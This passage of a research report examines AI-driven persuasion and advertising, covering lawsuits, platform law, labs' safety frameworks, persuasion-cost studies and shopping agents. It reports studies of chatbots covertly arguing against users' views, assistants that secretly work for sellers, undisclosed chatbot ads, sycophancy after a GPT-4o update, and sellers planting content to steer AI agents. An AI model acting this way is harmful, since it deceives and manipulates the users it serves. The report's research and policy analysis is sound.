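In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. Under California law, the design had to be a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm, but it did not have to be the only cause. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million as punishment. Meta's total share of $4.2 million is about what it earns from advertising in nine minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to what the companies might have to pay in the thousands of similar cases, although other juries are free to decide differently.

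A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Google appealed days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

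Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state had accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, including from sexual exploitation. The penalty was much larger because the jury counted thousands of violations of a consumer protection law, rather than one person's injuries. The verdict is weaker evidence of how juries view feed design because feed design was only part of the case.

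### Immunity and free speech

One of platforms' two main defences against such claims is Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which a platform is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in the Los Angeles cases, ruled in 2023 that the negligence claims could proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the platforms' features caused harm regardless of what the user was watching.

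That year, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in a parallel group of cases, allowed product-defect claims about weak parental controls but held that Section 230 blocked those about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. Two courts in California therefore differed on whether the same feature could support a claim.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit ruled in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. It held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own speech. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim about Facebook's algorithm, reasoning that ordering posts is part of publishing them.

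If recommendations are a platform's own speech, the second defence becomes stronger, because the First Amendment limits how far the government can regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own content rules. The Court left open whether a platform is also expressing itself when its feed responds only to what users do.

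California passed a law in 2024 that prohibits platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. New York passed a similar law. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, argued that California's law violated free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand for the time being. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed expresses a message would depend on how its algorithm worked. They blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default.

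On this reasoning, a feed that simply follows clicks may have less constitutional protection than one whose owner deliberately promotes certain opinions. This would make it easier to defend laws against addictive feeds but harder to stop an owner from using a feed to influence an election.

Advertising has weaker legal protection than other speech, and misleading advertising has none. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", a realistic AI-generated person who is not recognisable as a real one. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An AI label can reduce an ad's clicks by far more than using AI increases them, so a large advertiser might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to disclose.

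### Persuasion in AI companies' own rules

AI companies also set limits on their models through safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, mainly because of its political writing.

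OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. From then on, it tracked only abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

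In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, and if the expected harm would be on a severe scale. DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in its manipulation experiments, had not reached this threshold.

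The two companies disagree less than this suggests, since both reserve their strictest measures for severe harm. Moving opinions by ten points in a conversation does not meet OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI could reasonably say that an ordinary usage policy is the right way to handle it. But a usage policy, unlike DeepMind's framework, does not commit the company to measuring how persuasive each new model is, so a sudden increase is more likely to go unnoticed.

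European rules narrow the difference further. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the AI Act requires these developers to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign.

These frameworks are unlikely to affect an ad-writing model. AdLlama was far smaller than the models they cover, and a modest rise in clicks is far from a severe harm.

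### Small losses and missing evidence

Suppose an ad system leads 10 million people to spend an extra €3 a month on things they do not value. Together they lose €360 million a year, but each loses only €36, which few would call significant harm.

Under the AI Act, a regulator could argue that a group had suffered significant harm even if each person's loss was trivial. The Act's introductory text mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission's guidelines treat the scale of a harm as one sign of its significance. It is unclear whether a court would add up the losses this way.

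Consumer law is better suited to this problem. A misleading ad can break the EU's existing rules on unfair practices if it is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have bought, even if the harm is not significant. The US Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy on unfair practices allows a small harm to many people to count as substantial. But it also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and a company could argue that anyone can scroll past an ad.

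These laws work best when an ad contains something false. If every statement is true and the system has only learned to show the ad when people are easiest to persuade, a regulator has to prove that the timing was unfair. A regulator would face a similar problem with the chatbot that promoted sponsored books, mostly without making false claims. The DSA would often not apply to such a chatbot, since a shop that sells only its own goods is not an online platform.

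Regulators also lack the evidence they would need. Finding the 18 extra loans required showing the same ad to similar people at different times, which only the platform or the lender could easily do. The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, but records of what happened are a poor substitute for an experiment. The AI Act's ban does not require advertisers to test whether their sales come from people who are worse off for buying.

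## What cheaper and more capable persuasion would change

Regulators already find it hard to prove that a truthful, well-timed ad has harmed anyone. The problem would grow if AI persuasion became much cheaper or more effective. AI safety researcher Beth Barnes examined that possibility in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), before ChatGPT existed.

### A forecast from 2021

Machine learning works best on tasks with quick, plentiful feedback, and persuasion is one of them. A company can test two ads on real users, or pay people to chat with a model and then ask them what they think. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. That is about 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to build their reward model. Barnes acknowledged that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe or act on later.

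Demand is also large. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020. Barnes doubted that all this money would turn into good research, since an AI laboratory, DeepMind, rather than a drug company, built the protein-folding system AlphaFold. Advertising differs from drug development in that Meta both sells ads and develops AI.

According to Barnes, persuaders are limited mostly by how little time they have with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than ads do, but no campaign can supply a friend for every voter. An AI that was only as persuasive as a person could therefore have a large effect if people spent hours a week with it.

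Barnes described three levels of ability, each defined by what the AI could achieve with about half the people who tried it.

| Level | What happens to about half of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | After talking to it for as long as they like, they trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
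| Assistant | They expect better advice from it than from friends, let it filter their information, and become tied to the product | 30% |

Each probability is the chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the technology becomes possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. Barnes called them "very made-up numbers". The probabilities have no fixed deadline, so nobody can score them until AI can plan this way.

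Fluent text conversation arrived within the five years that Barnes expected. But moving opinions on one policy by about 13 points, with most of the change gone months later, falls far short of becoming someone's most trusted source. The assistant is probably the closest of the three levels. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, though this does not show how many trust them more than their friends. Barnes also warned that training on customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, and the 2025 GPT-4o update produced one.

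Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world, since if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible somewhere. This is a fair challenge, but it is early to expect an answer. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), US campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages in October 2026, and used them only sometimes to persuade. A shift of one or two points would also be hard to detect in an election result.

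### Four factors behind total influence

How much AI persuasion changes depends on more than how well it argues:

total influence = people reached × attention per person × effect per unit of attention × share of the effect that lasts

Because the factors multiply, a large improvement in one achieves little if another is close to zero.

| Factor | What lower cost would change | What greater skill would change |
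|---|---|---|
| People reached | Little for paid ads, because the slot costs far more than the text. More for posts and messages that are free to send | Better text wins more auctions and more shares |
| Attention per person | A long individual conversation becomes affordable | More people start a conversation and stay in it |
| Effect per unit of attention | Persuaders can test many more versions | The effect rises, up to some unknown limit |
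| Share that lasts | Persuaders can afford to contact people again | Unclear, because most studies measure only the immediate effect |

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's reach usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The contest between AI and human experts fits this argument, since AI moved opinions by about 13 points and untrained people by 4.7, making the best persuader less than three times as effective as an ordinary one. In an ad auction, though, being more persuasive also increases an ad's reach.

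Political and commercial persuasion may differ most in how much attention they get. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

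This is good evidence that owning a popular chatbot does not give a company easy control over its users' politics. A 1-point effect would still amount to a million people if the chatbot had 100 million users, but an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. The result applies less well to shopping, because a user may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, while someone who asks a chatbot which boots to buy is already discussing the product.

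More skilled persuasion may increase the effect of each exposure by less than the contest with experts suggests. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which personalised messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. In the *Science* study, however, conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. The choice of technique may explain part of this conflict. Motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing, was often the least effective method in the trials PsyPost describes, and a similar strategy did badly in the *Science* study.

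A persuader could make up for fading effects through repeated contact. Barnes points out that persuasion does not have to be permanent if people return to the persuader before it wears off. But repetition can backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support action, while those who trusted it became more likely to support action. Cheap repetition may therefore do more for a brand people already like than for one they distrust.

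### What it costs to change one vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how much the cost of reaching people adds to the cost of persuading them. In a survey experiment, they compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained.

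The researchers then bought ads on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and calculated the cost per lasting change of mind, which they call a vote.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chat, recruited with ads on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chat, recruited with ads on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
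| Chat, recruited through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

The AI accounted for very little of the cost per vote. About 5 cents of the $3.68 spent on each person recruited with ordinary ads paid for the language model. If the model had been free, the cost per vote would have fallen from $74 to $73. The 5-cent price is still realistic, since the AI sales agent tested on 100 shopping and service websites cost 6 cents per conversation.

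The comparison with the YouTube ad is much less certain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects. They assumed that a chat would keep 100% of its effect, which they acknowledge could be too generous. With the median answer, the ad would cost about $7 per vote instead of $100. If chats also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $530 per vote instead of $74. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes chatbot persuasion expensive than about whether it is cheaper than advertising.

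Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1 to chat with the chatbot, only 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaign ads are easier to scale up, but under their own assumptions the two methods have similar effects. The chatbot would gain about 440 votes per million people who saw its ad, and the YouTube ad would gain 500. Using the experts' median answer for the YouTube ad would raise its total to 7,000 and support that conclusion much more strongly.

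### A million ad views or a few thousand conversations

A shop faces a similar choice. Suppose the shoe shop from the earlier example has $10,000 to spend, and that:

- Ad views cost $10 per thousand, so the budget buys a million.
- The ad causes 10 extra purchases per 100,000 views.
- A conversation costs $3.68, including 5 cents for the model, so the budget buys about 2,700.
- Five of every 100 conversations lead to a purchase that would not have happened otherwise.

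The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Situation | Extra sales from ads | Extra sales from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100 | 136 |
| The model costs nothing | 100 | 138 |
| Reaching people costs half as much | 200 | 268 |
| Both kinds of message are twice as persuasive | 200 | 272 |
| Only two in 100 conversations add a sale | 100 | 54 |

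In this example, a conversation is 500 times as effective as an ad view, but total sales are similar because the shop can afford far more views. Conversations produce more sales than ads if at least 3.7 in 100 lead to an extra sale. Researchers have not measured this share well for ordinary shopping.

Each extra sale costs far less if the shop doesn't have to pay for attention. When a visitor already on its website opens a chat, the conversation costs about 6 cents. At five extra sales per 100 conversations, each extra sale costs $1.20 instead of $74. Cheap language models therefore matter most to companies whose websites people already visit.

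### Limits on persuasion at scale

People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so Barnes does not expect a short conversation with an untrusted stranger to change important decisions easily. Political loyalties seem to support this, since only about 5% of Americans switched which main party they leaned toward between 2011 and 2017.

Wariness does not stop all persuasion. In an experiment on voting summarised by Nature Asia (2025), an AI swayed participants' views even though they knew it would try to persuade them. People also cannot resist persuasion they don't notice. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, put undisclosed personalised ads in a chatbot's answers, and many participants said that the AI had affected their decisions. Wariness probably protects people best when a lot is at stake, so someone who would never convert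 to a new religion could still be persuaded to make many small purchases.

Attention is a firmer limit. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. Cheap content makes attention harder for each persuader to get. According to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026), much AI-generated material is optimised to grab attention, but users don't have more time to look at it. If twice as many posts compete for the same hour of scrolling, the average post gets half as much time. This limit does little to restrain Meta or OpenAI, because people already use their products.

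Rival advertisers could also cancel each other out. If two coffee brands adopt equally good AI persuaders, each may keep its half of the market while paying more for advertising. Most persuasion experiments don't test this because each participant hears from only one side. However, both brands want people to drink more coffee, and hardly anyone pays for ads that encourage saving. Better persuasion could therefore increase total consumer spending even if market shares stay the same. Rivals might also have unequal access to AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

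People may come to trust all such messages less. The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that researchers warn sponsored conversations could affect trust. Lower trust would limit persuasion, but probably slowly. An advertiser gets the full benefit of its own misleading ad, while the resulting distrust affects every advertiser, so each one has too little reason to stop. The distrust would also hurt those with something true and useful to say, such as a charity raising money after an earthquake.

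A platform has more reason than a single advertiser to protect users' trust, because it wants them to stay for years. This discourages platforms from showing ads that people find annoying, and Meta's auction already penalises ads that people hide. It does less to discourage persuasion that people don't notice. If a chatbot steers someone towards mediocre boots, they will probably blame the boots rather than the chatbot, and keep using it.

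### Who would gain

Platforms are in the best position to benefit because they sell the attention that everyone else needs. If AI made all ads more effective, advertisers would bid more for ad space, and part of the gain would go to the platforms. A platform with its own chatbot could also persuade users at the 6-cent price, while outsiders would have to pay to reach them.

Cheaper and more capable persuasion could benefit either small advertisers or large ones. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that durably changing public opinion at scale will stay difficult, and that AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But they also warn that the large companies, campaigns and states best able to deploy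 the most capable systems could gain influence.

In advertising, cheap text would probably help small firms most at first. Once larger competitors have equally good text, money for ad slots matters more, and small firms have less of it.

Consumers gain if the persuasion that works best is also informative. AI's advantage in conversation came from supplying a large number of claims, and a shopper who learns that a cheaper boot is equally waterproof is better off whoever paid for the message. This benefit depends on the claims being accurate, and shoppers' own impressions would be a poor check. In the contest with experts, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces, and that much existing advocacy is already selective or misleading. Much advertising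 is too.

### AI that filters feeds or shops for the user

Barnes suggested that people could defend themselves with AI that separates manipulative content from useful information. The browser extensions in the feed experiments did a simple version of this by moving hostile posts down. A shopping agent could do more by reading every offer for the buyer, who then would not have to see any ads.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent for waterproof boots under $120. The agent collects 300 listings, removes those that exceed the budget once delivery is included, checks independent tests and shows the buyer three pairs. A false countdown clock on a listing would not hurry the buyer, who never sees it. The agent can also read far more than a person can, so sellers would gain less by competing for attention and more by offering a better price.

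Sellers would then try to persuade the agent. They could write product descriptions aimed at language models, or plant favourable reviews where agents look for evidence. SEE Check describes a similar danger in news and health information, where propagandists have a growing reason to manipulate what AI assistants learn. One successful trick could mislead every customer who used the same agent, whereas human shoppers make different mistakes.

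The agent's owner may also have interests that conflict with the user's.

| Who provides the agent | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|
| A shop | It earns more when the user buys its own high-margin goods |
| A platform that sells ads | It earns more when sponsors' products do well |
| A separate company that charges a subscription | Smaller, unless it also takes commission from sellers |
| The user, running a downloaded model | Little, but the user has to set it up and keep it working |

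Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that looked like an assistant but worked for the seller, and most participants did not notice. A simple way to check an agent for this bias would be to ask it about things the user doesn't need and count how often it recommends buying nothing. A company that earns commission on its agent's sales would have an incentive to build one that does badly on this test.

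Even an agent with no conflict of interest needs access to the feed or shop. The extension in the longest feed experiment, for example, did not work on phones. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI becomes more powerful. These checks may keep persuasive bots out, but they could also block an agent that filters the feed for a user, and a platform that sells ads would have little reason to make an exception.

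Filters could also narrow what people see. Barnes feared that people who worried about manipulation by other AIs would filter out content that disagreed with their ideology. *Believe Me* describes a tool that instead presents several perspectives on a story. This could help with articles that mislead by omission, which may contain no false statement for a fact-checker to correct, but only if the tool reaches people who will use it. A phone maker could solve that by turning such a tool on by default, but it would then have a lot of influence over what its customers read.
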